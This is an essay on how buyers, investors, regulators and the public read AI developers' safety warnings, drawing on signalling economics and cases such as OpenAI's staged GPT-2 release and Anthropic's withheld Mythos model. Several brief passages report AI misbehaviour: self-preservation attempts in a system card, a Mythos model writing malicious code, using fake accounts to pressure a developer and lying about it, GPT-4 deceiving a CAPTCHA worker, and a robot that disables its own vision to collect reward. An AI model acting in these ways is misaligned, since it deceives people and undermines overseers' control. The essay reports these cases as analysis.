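# How AI Developers' Safety Warnings Are Read by Buyers, Investors, Regulators and the Public

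## What safety warnings are and what makes a signal credible

A safety warning is a public statement by an AI developer that its own model, or the technology it works on, is dangerous. Some warnings concern a single system, such as a model that can find security holes in widely used software. Others concern AI as a whole, such as a chief executive's warning that it could cause a catastrophe. Companies in other industries also warn about their products, often because the law requires it, but a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't make the cigarettes more appealing. In AI, the dangerous ability is often also the selling point. For example, a model that can break into a bank's network can also show the bank where its network is weak.

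A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling people that the product is powerful. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a paper in economic theory, starts from this puzzle. Its example is the April 2026 announcement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. The public learned both that there was a hazard to guard against and that Anthropic had built something able to discover it. Anthropic conveyed part of the second point directly by publishing summaries of the model's test scores beside the warning. But if dangerous abilities tend to come with technical progress, people can infer progress from a warning alone.

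Some people read AI developers' safety warnings as advertising, others as sincere judgements of risk, and others as attempts to shape regulation. These groups are not always talking about the same kind of statement.

### Four kinds of warning

A withholding announcement combines a warning with a decision to withhold a model or limit its release. The developer may still supply the model to chosen customers (restricted access) or publish weaker versions before stronger ones (staged release). Outsiders can at least see that the model is not generally available, so they can consider the developer's action as well as its warning.

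Developers usually report risks in system cards without making any such sacrifice. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tested abilities and risks, and most cards accompany a commercial release. In May 2025 the technology writer Gruber (2025) quoted the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models and called it "a bit of an eye-opener". Anthropic reported little evidence of systematic deception or of the models hiding their abilities during tests. It did report attempts at self-preservation in extreme circumstances, and it released the models anyway.

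Executives also make general statements about the technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements name no product and commit their signatories to very little.

Unlike the other warnings, risk factors are mandatory. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the hazards to the investment. Leaving one out can bring a lawsuit, so lawyers tend to list many. A danger's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that the company's leaders think about it much, though they have good reason not to state anything false.

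The cases that recur in the debate date from 2019 to 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, and then released the model in stages. In 2022 Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a comparable product. On 7 April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, and gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra followed in September 2026, and Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company to prospective shareholders, followed in October.

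### Sincerity, danger and gain

Arguments about safety warnings often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the danger is real, and whether the speaker gains by giving it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

A safety warning can be sincere or insincere, true or false, and good or bad for the developer's business, and any of the eight combinations could occur. Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into hospital networks. Its engineers may believe this and be right, and then hospitals may pay for early access, or a less scrupulous rival may take the market with a similar model. The engineers may also believe it and be wrong because they tested the model only against outdated software, and their false alarm could attract customers or frighten them off. Or the marketing department may issue the warning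 without believing it. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company may profit from the false claim or get caught. The warning could also be true without marketing knowing it, because nobody there asked the engineers, and the company could again win or lose business.

The most common mistake is to conclude that a company's warning is insincere because the company profits from it. Locksmiths also profit from warning about burglars, and burglary is a real risk. People who know AI developers personally are more prone to conclude that the danger is real because the developers are sincere, since it is hard to remember that colleagues who are earnestly worried could be wrong.

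Each question also needs its own evidence, and outside testing helps answer the one about danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged in "sustained, unsanctioned activity" directed at real people. According to Semafor, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, set up fake accounts to press a human developer to accept it, and then lied, saying it had made an innocent mistake. The institute was testing skill at cyberattacks, so the models were partly doing what the testers had asked. Even so, someone other than the seller has provided information about the danger, though it doesn't explain why either company issues warnings.

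Sincerity is harder to establish, partly because the speaker is a company, where researchers, lawyers and a publicity team may all have worked on the same announcement for different reasons. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, advises against equating what a signal conveys with what its sender intended. If every signal is assumed to be deliberate, anyone who questions its meaning is accusing the sender of bad faith, and the discussion becomes a quarrel about character. A warning can work as an advertisement even if nobody at the company wanted one. Rosenstock also maintains that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They do so only if companies that make them reliably behave differently from companies that do not.

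### When a cost makes a signal credible

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They use "signal" to mean a statement or act from which others infer something they cannot observe directly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell, before hiring, how productive an applicant will be. Asking doesn't help if every applicant will claim to be excellent. Spence showed that education could still inform the employer, even if it taught nothing useful, provided that less able applicants needed more money and effort to obtain it than abler ones did.

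In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5 units, a less productive applicant who studies nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying, so does not study. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, and so does study. The employer's belief that educated applicants are better proves correct, and the arrangement sustains itself. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. Such a signal is called separating, because only one type of sender uses it and the receiver can therefore tell the types apart.

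A signal pools when all types use it, and the receiver then learns nothing from it. This can happen even when the signal is costly. Suppose half of job applicants are productive and half are unproductive. An employer pays 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education, whom it assumes to be unproductive, and the average value of 1.5 to everyone else. Both types then study, because after the cost of education the unproductive applicants end up with 1.1 and the productive ones with 1.3, while either would get 1 without it. The employer knows no more than before. A costly signal is therefore informative only if it costs too much for those about whom it would be untrue.

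An announcement that a model is too dangerous to release is credible only if withholding the model costs a truthful developer less than it costs a bluffer. Lost sales work against this, because a powerful model would have sold better than a mediocre one. But the developer of a dangerous model also avoids the harm it would have suffered from releasing it, which can make withholding cheaper for the truthful developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model would earn 10 and cost its developer 8 in lawsuits and lost trust once criminals misused it, while a harmless model would earn 3 and cost nothing. Withholding then costs the developer of the dangerous model 2 and the developer of the harmless one 3. If a reputation for having built a powerful model is worth 2.5, only the truthful developer will withhold. But if misuse would cost the developer only 5, because the victims cannot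 sue or the public does not care, the truthful developer gives up 5 by withholding and the bluffer still gives up 3. Any reputation valuable enough to persuade the truthful developer will then persuade the bluffer too. The example suggests that the credibility of a withholding announcement depends on who would have paid for the damage, as well as on how much revenue the company gave up.

In Spence's essay, signals must also come in suitable sizes. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, no threshold would separate the applicants, because both the more and less productive would get one unit and neither would get three. AI developers have more flexibility because they can choose how long to withhold a model and from whom. Spence also limited the analysis to senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and issue warnings repeatedly,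 so reputation could partly replace the burden that makes education a credible signal in the job market. But this would work only if the public eventually learned which warnings were true. When a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, the public can't easily tell whether the warning prevented one or was a false alarm.

### When talk alone is informative

Much of what executives say about AI risk is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener cannot check it at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still inform to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

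*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the idea with an employer who has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant called Sally. If high ability would leave Sally bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, the employer can believe what she says about her ability, because lying would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays more and poor performance goes unnoticed, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, fully revealing talk corresponds to separating in costly signalling, and "babbling", in which the words have no connection with the facts, corresponds to pooling.

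Crawford and Sobel found that between these extremes, a speaker with a stake in the listener's response can still be believable if the speaker stays vague. Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact figures would not be credible, because the listener would subtract the exaggeration and the developer would add more. But the developer can credibly use "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The listener will then take "low" to mean about 0.15 and "high" to mean about 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like the listener to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer does better by truthfully saying "low". The drawback is that "high" covers everything from modest to extreme risk. If the developer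 wants an overstatement of 0.25 or more, even a two-word scale conveys no information.

How closely a developer's interests match its audience's depends on the audience. A developer that has found flaws in other companies' software wants those companies to fix them, and the companies want the same, so they have reason to believe it. Customers deciding how much to pay are more like the employer in Sally's second case, because the developer would like them to think the model is highly capable whether or not it is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* adds a competitor that wants to know whether it is falling behind. The paper treats a public warning as one message to both defenders and that competitor, so the developer cannot address one without the other hearing it too.

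Farrell and Rabin note that a rational listener can always treat cheap talk as meaningless, but that people don't. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, in their words, "Why would she want me to think that?" When the speaker is an AI company, that question usually has more than one answer.

### Disclosures that others can check

System cards contain test results that someone with access to the model could in principle check by repeating the tests. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed sellers in roughly this position. A salesman may reveal or conceal each fact he knows about a product, but cannot misstate any. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable. A salesman with excellent facts will therefore reveal them. One with merely good facts must do so too, or the buyer will group his product with worse ones, and the same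 reasoning applies to each less favourable set of facts. The buyer's suspicion thus leads the salesman to disclose everything.

The result rests on a strong assumption, which Milgrom acknowledges, that the buyer can tell whether the seller has withheld information. Outsiders cannot tell this about an AI developer because they do not know which tests it ran.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. A developer can similarly disclose everything in a 244-page system card and still choose what most readers will notice. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, complained that Anthropic had reported setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card recorded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking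 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a model's input, and that the handling of self-harm risks had declined. The researchers saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded the pattern as common to the leading developers.

In Milgrom's model of a salesman, everyone agrees on which facts are favourable, but the audiences for an AI developer's findings may disagree. A finding that an AI system can break into networks may be good news to a customer in the security business and bad news to a regulator. It is then unclear what to infer from a developer's silence, because a sceptical regulator will suspect a hidden danger while a sceptical customer will suspect that the system isn't much good.

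Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Among safety warnings, executives' general statements lie close to the cheap-talk end. Risk factors in securities filings lie further along, because false ones are punishable by law. Findings in a system card approach the verifiable end only when the developer gives independent testers access.

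### Four ways to pay for a promise

Spence's applicants signal qualities they already have, but developers more often want to signal what they will do, such as withhold a dangerous model or stop work if a test goes badly. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then also a member of OpenAI's board, examined signals of intention in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions* describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender incurs a loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

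| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct alter the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
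| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can win some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A developer ties its hands when it publishes a safety threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own written policy requires extra safeguards or a halt. Ignoring the threshold later would damage the developer's reputation. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified the revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude as an installment cost.

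Even these signals may not prove much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest concluded that sunk costs and installment costs work poorly. An aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one, because trust gives it time until it can strike. It will therefore make any sacrifice the restrained state would make, so the two send the same signal, as in Spence's pooling. Tying hands works better in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed the gain, which could be enormous in this case.

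Money a company has already spent on safety may also fail to show that it is careful, because a reckless developer may value a reputation for caution just as much if it brings customers, recruits and lenient treatment from regulators. But a developer that breaks a promise still has to face courts, customers and competitors, whereas a state with overwhelming power might not have to face anyone. Tying hands should therefore be more persuasive from a company than from Patell and Guest's hypothetical superpower.

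Signalling models usually assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but the people in charge of a government change, and so do their aims. The same is true of companies. A founder may make a commitment sincerely and then lose control of the board, or may change their mind once more money is at stake.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms, although there is little precedent for using them to show restraint. Their example is escrow, in which the sender hands assets to a third party and gets them back only if it keeps its word. An AI developer could similarly deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it released a model above its own safety threshold. Someone outside the company would still need to be able to tell whether a model had crossed that threshold.

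## The view that warnings advertise capability

A developer that makes no such deposit and allows no outside testing asks people to take its warning on trust. Many critics instead read the warning as an advertisement, because calling a system dangerous implies that it is capable.

ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) argues that AI companies can talk about the dangers of their products because they are also selling a story of revolutionary power, and a promise to make life a bit easier "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch". It contrasts them with Ford, whose chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck with speeches about how much deadlier it will make the roads. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who told the BBC that the warnings are "part of this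 pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

Bender wrote the book *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. On KQED, a public broadcaster in California, Hanna described the usual pitches for AI. Managers hear that competitors will leave them "in the dust", and teachers hear that they are failing to prepare their students for work. These pitches don't mention catastrophe, but they fit well with talk of it, since a manager would not want a competitor to be the first to use a tool that frightens people.

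Critics often call the phenomenon "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems that cannot do what their sellers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology. One of its examples is US Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments would use emotion-recognition software to identify dissidents in public with extreme accuracy. The worry assumes that the software works, so it also serves as an endorsement of the product.

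Vinsel's word describes critics, so it helps explain how a seller's claims spread through people who dislike the seller, but it doesn't explain why a seller would make frightening claims in the first place. Vice suggested a sales motive in its introduction to *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, describing talk of ruin as what "people tell you when they're selling something".

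### How danger could sell a product

A warning can work as an advertisement only if people take danger as a sign of power. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story almost unchanged. According to the article, OpenAI left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. OpenAI had volunteered the story, perhaps because such tales are "the best advertising money can't buy".

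Danger suggests capability only when the harm comes from the product doing something well, such as writing a convincing lie. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is dangerous because it works badly, like a car with bad brakes.

Withholding a model makes it hard for others to test the developer's claims about what it can do. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who opposed OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that other researchers need the code to check extraordinary results. Zhang was willing to trust OpenAI in this case, but expected less honest developers to follow its example. The technology writer Om Malik saw the same problem in the name Mythos. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) describes a mythos as a story that people receive rather than verify, which makes it an odd name for a safety company to give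 its most powerful model.

Buyers in Milgrom's model would normally hold such secrecy against a product, because they assume that a salesman who withholds information is hiding bad news. A safety warning gives the salesman a respectable reason to withhold it. People who would otherwise have ignored an unreleased product with no published tests may instead imagine that it is powerful.

Journalists do much to spread these warnings, and some speakers reach them far more easily than others. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that the ability to create hype is unevenly spread, and that charismatic leaders often champion hype. A chief executive's alarm is more likely to make headlines than a graduate student's doubts about the tests.

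If this works, the company looks both more advanced and more careful than its rivals. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, argues that looking careful is the real aim, because the developer wants people to think that only it can handle what it has built. Tangermann, a writer for the technology site Futurism, thinks the industry hopes to sell itself as the remedy for a situation it helped create. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* adds that the companies warning of catastrophe are also speeding up deployment.

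Kherroubi Garcia traces the tactic to the 1970s, when Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer with a rival computer company, accused IBM's salespeople of instilling "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in customers who were considering his machines. This history gives the argument limited support, because IBM's salespeople spread fear of a rival's product to sell their own. Fear of a company's own product should drive customers away, unless they are more afraid of going without it. That greater fear is plausible for a tool that finds security holes, but much less so for one that helps with homework.

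Kherroubi Garcia also includes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is a non-profit with no model to sell. If people with nothing to sell also issue warnings, readers can't infer a commercial motive from a warning alone.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

These critics' favorite precedent is GPT-2. Kherroubi Garcia quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement alongside Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, and ScheerPost describes "too dangerous to release" as a move the industry has made before.

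GPT-2 could continue any passage a user gave it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

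On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

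OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that others could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so first and to give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was hiring people to work on "cutting-edge language models".

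Language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work describes open sharing as routine and expected in the field. Google had released its own language model, BERT, months earlier, and Zhang believed no AI lab had ever before cited safety as a reason for refusing to open its work. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported two main complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). One was that GPT-2 was nothing special and the media should ignore it. The other was that OpenAI had no reason for secrecy except to generate hype.

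The second complaint drew on OpenAI's handling of the press. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher Gardner knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," Gardner wrote in a post that The Next Web reproduced. The digital-rights group EFF made the same objection about access and complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

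EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that someone who finds a flaw keeps quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. But no maker could fix the problem of convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should "stop making babies". Because LeCun worked for a competitor, he had as much reason to belittle the announcement as the announcer had to inflate it, so his joke deserves some of the suspicion that critics apply to warnings.

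The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special now looks wrong. OpenAI had mostly enlarged an existing design, as the researchers said, but the results were much better. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word after a long passage. Researchers measure performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. On an easier test that uses Wikipedia articles, the improvement was slight, from 18.3 to 17.48.

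People who read the model's output could also see the difference. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled how hard it had been in 2016 to find a single plausible sentence in a dialogue model's output, and described the shock of reading GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. Zhang noticed that the unicorns had one horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and at first thought the unselected samples had similar faults. According to a later correction, Zhang had linked to the wrong samples, and the right ones were much closer to those OpenAI had chosen to display. Even if the announcement was an advertisement, it was fairly accurate.

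In February 2019, OpenAI did not commit to releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. It adopted staged release in May and had published all four sizes by November.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of largest model | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Withheld the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing the two largest versions with chosen partners |
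| August | 774 million | 50% | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Saw "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI left gaps between releases to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its fuller account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By August it had some outside results, including a study in which Cornell University researchers showed people articles that GPT-2 had written and a human had selected. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a usable one would probably need to reach at least 99.9%.

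MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinion was still divided that month. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model that others could copy so easily, but that it might set a good precedent. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated GPT-2, said that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop copying. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

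When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, one of its reasons was that readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an OpenAI partner, had used four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, to show that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda.

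### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from news coverage of GPT-2, not from OpenAI's February announcement. OpenAI had expressed concern about what people might do with large language models and admitted that it might be making the wrong decision. According to The Next Web, its representatives later explained that they had not known the model was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe. Some headlines were less measured, such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", which EFF cited.

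OpenAI still bears some responsibility for the coverage. It sent journalists an email that was half about one model and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general. The Next Web saw these as separate stories and concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". As an easy alternative, EFF suggested bringing journalists together with outside experts before publication.

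The GPT-2 episode shows that announcing a decision to withhold a model can generate publicity, but it is unclear whether OpenAI wanted publicity in order to sell anything. OpenAI said it might be mistaken, which advertisers don't usually do, although one might do so to appear modest. It also had no language model on sale in 2019, so any gain had to come through recruits, funders or reputation. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but the headlines about GPT-2 may have had nothing to do with the investment.

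People can also want publicity for a warning because they want others to act on it. Zelikman defended OpenAI partly on these grounds, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", arguing that refusing to publish the model had more emotional force than promising to publish it once the law had caught up, and that it was better to have the debate over a fairly harmless model than to wait for a dangerous one.

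Some of the people responsible for the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. A critic can read the second decision as a repeat of a tactic that had worked. It is also consistent with sincere concern, since someone who feared the misuse of language models in 2019 would probably have feared it more in 2026, when the models were far stronger.

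### What the lack of reported harm shows

GPT-2 caused no known disaster, but this does not show that the warning was a false alarm. OpenAI had released only the smaller versions when it reported in August 2019 that it had found no malicious use. The period after November is better evidence, because anyone could then download the full model, and no large disinformation campaign that depended on it came to light. Either GPT-2 was not very dangerous, or the nine-month delay had given people time to prepare.

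They had not prepared by learning to detect GPT-2's output. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 10,000 of a million posts. The detector would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in every six flagged posts would be human. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of text, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

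Withholding the model also could not have stopped a determined government. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated what it would cost to train a copy. Training it in a month would take about 80 graphics processors. A server with eight of them rented for $7.34 an hour, or around $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error, which is too much for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a state trying to influence a foreign election. Howard still expected withholding to provide at least a couple of months of "breathing room" and thought this worthwhile, but did not decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

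The case that the delay succeeded is therefore weak, but the warning wasn't quite a false alarm, because the kinds of misuse on OpenAI's list did occur. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that had used its models to write text such as comments and articles. It had seen no sign that the models had greatly increased the operations' audiences. Those models were far more capable than GPT-2, so the cases are not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. They suggest that OpenAI had identified a real form of misuse but perhaps overestimated how much it depended on good prose. Zelikman had noted in 2019 that fake news didn't need to be convincing or even consistent, as long as it roughly repeated its headline.

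Clark came to a similar view of the timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective in which Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about the future and still probably get the date wrong. By then, Willison noted, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20, or one five-thousandth of Howard's estimate. Clark had also become wary of policies that depend on "a very confident risk model", according to another passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*.

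OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks most like a premature alarm about a real problem. One would expect premature alarms both from a company that exaggerates its products and from cautious people dealing with something new. A household that buys fire insurance and has no fire hasn't made a mistake. Whether OpenAI made one depends on how likely serious misuse looked in February 2019 and how much the delay hindered other researchers, neither of which can be inferred from the absence of a disaster.

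### What the advertising view predicts

If warnings are advertisements, developers should publicise dangers that imply skill, such as a model's ability to hack or persuade, much more than failures such as making things up or leaking customers' data. Sincere developers would publicise both kinds according to how serious they were, and developers who wanted to influence regulation would choose dangers that supported the rules they wanted. The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. OpenAI put the danger of convincing fake text first, but it also described the model's nonsense about underwater fires and later published a document about the model's biases.

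A developer that uses warnings as advertising should also want to control who examines its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommended that a neutral third party choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. A developer that believes its warning has good reason to accept this arrangement, because confirmation from outsiders would make others take the danger seriously, while one that is exaggerating has good reason to refuse. But a sincere developer might also refuse, because each additional person with access could leak the model. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

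The timing of warnings should also depend on their purpose. Warnings meant as advertising should appear near product launches, recruitment drives and share sales, and those meant to shape regulation should appear near hearings and draft laws. Sincere warnings should follow new findings about risk, even when the company has nothing to sell. In practice these purposes are hard to tell apart by timing, because a company often discovers what a model can do just before launching it. Private records would be more useful, because an advertiser has no reason to repeat its warnings in internal memos that customers will never see.

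The views differ most over what developers would do if customers began to avoid any company that described its models as dangerous. A company that had been using warnings to attract customers would stop issuing them, while one that believed its warnings would have reason to continue. One that wanted stricter rules might also continue, if it valued those rules more than the customers it lost.

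## The view that warnings report sincere judgements

One internal memo of this kind is public. In the autumn of 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues about why alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was still unsolved. A version was published that November under Hubinger's forum username, evhub, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. Hubinger may have intended to publish the memo from the start, and a sense of danger can also motivate staff. Still, the memo is roughly what one would expect if developers' public warnings report what their staff think.

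### Fears that came before the products

Several founders of AI companies expressed these fears before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Sam Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that December, and the company did not sell access to a language model until 2020.

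In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces his work on AI's risks to 2016. That year, while at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. Amodei and his co-authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so the paper is better evidence that he has long been interested in how AI goes wrong than that he has long feared catastrophe.

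Legg's thesis is probably the clearest case of a sincere warning, because he was a doctoral student with no investors to impress. Altman, by contrast, already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion at its launch, some of them because they shared the fear. A founder can raise money by warning of a danger, even without a product. Someone who wrote a sincere warning in 2015 may also no longer believe it. Still, the early texts rule out the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell chatbots.

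### Insiders who had little to gain

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote of his colleagues' belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received his shares.

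Coxon's departure resembles one of Spence's costly signals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and someone who thought the warnings were just marketing would have had good reason to stay for another two months. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still gain from enthusiasm about AI in general. His post also drew more than 115 million views, which is useful to someone looking for a new career. But the post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which neither would have paid him to say.

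Coxon's accusation was narrower than some of the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate against the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast competitors, but feared that it would.

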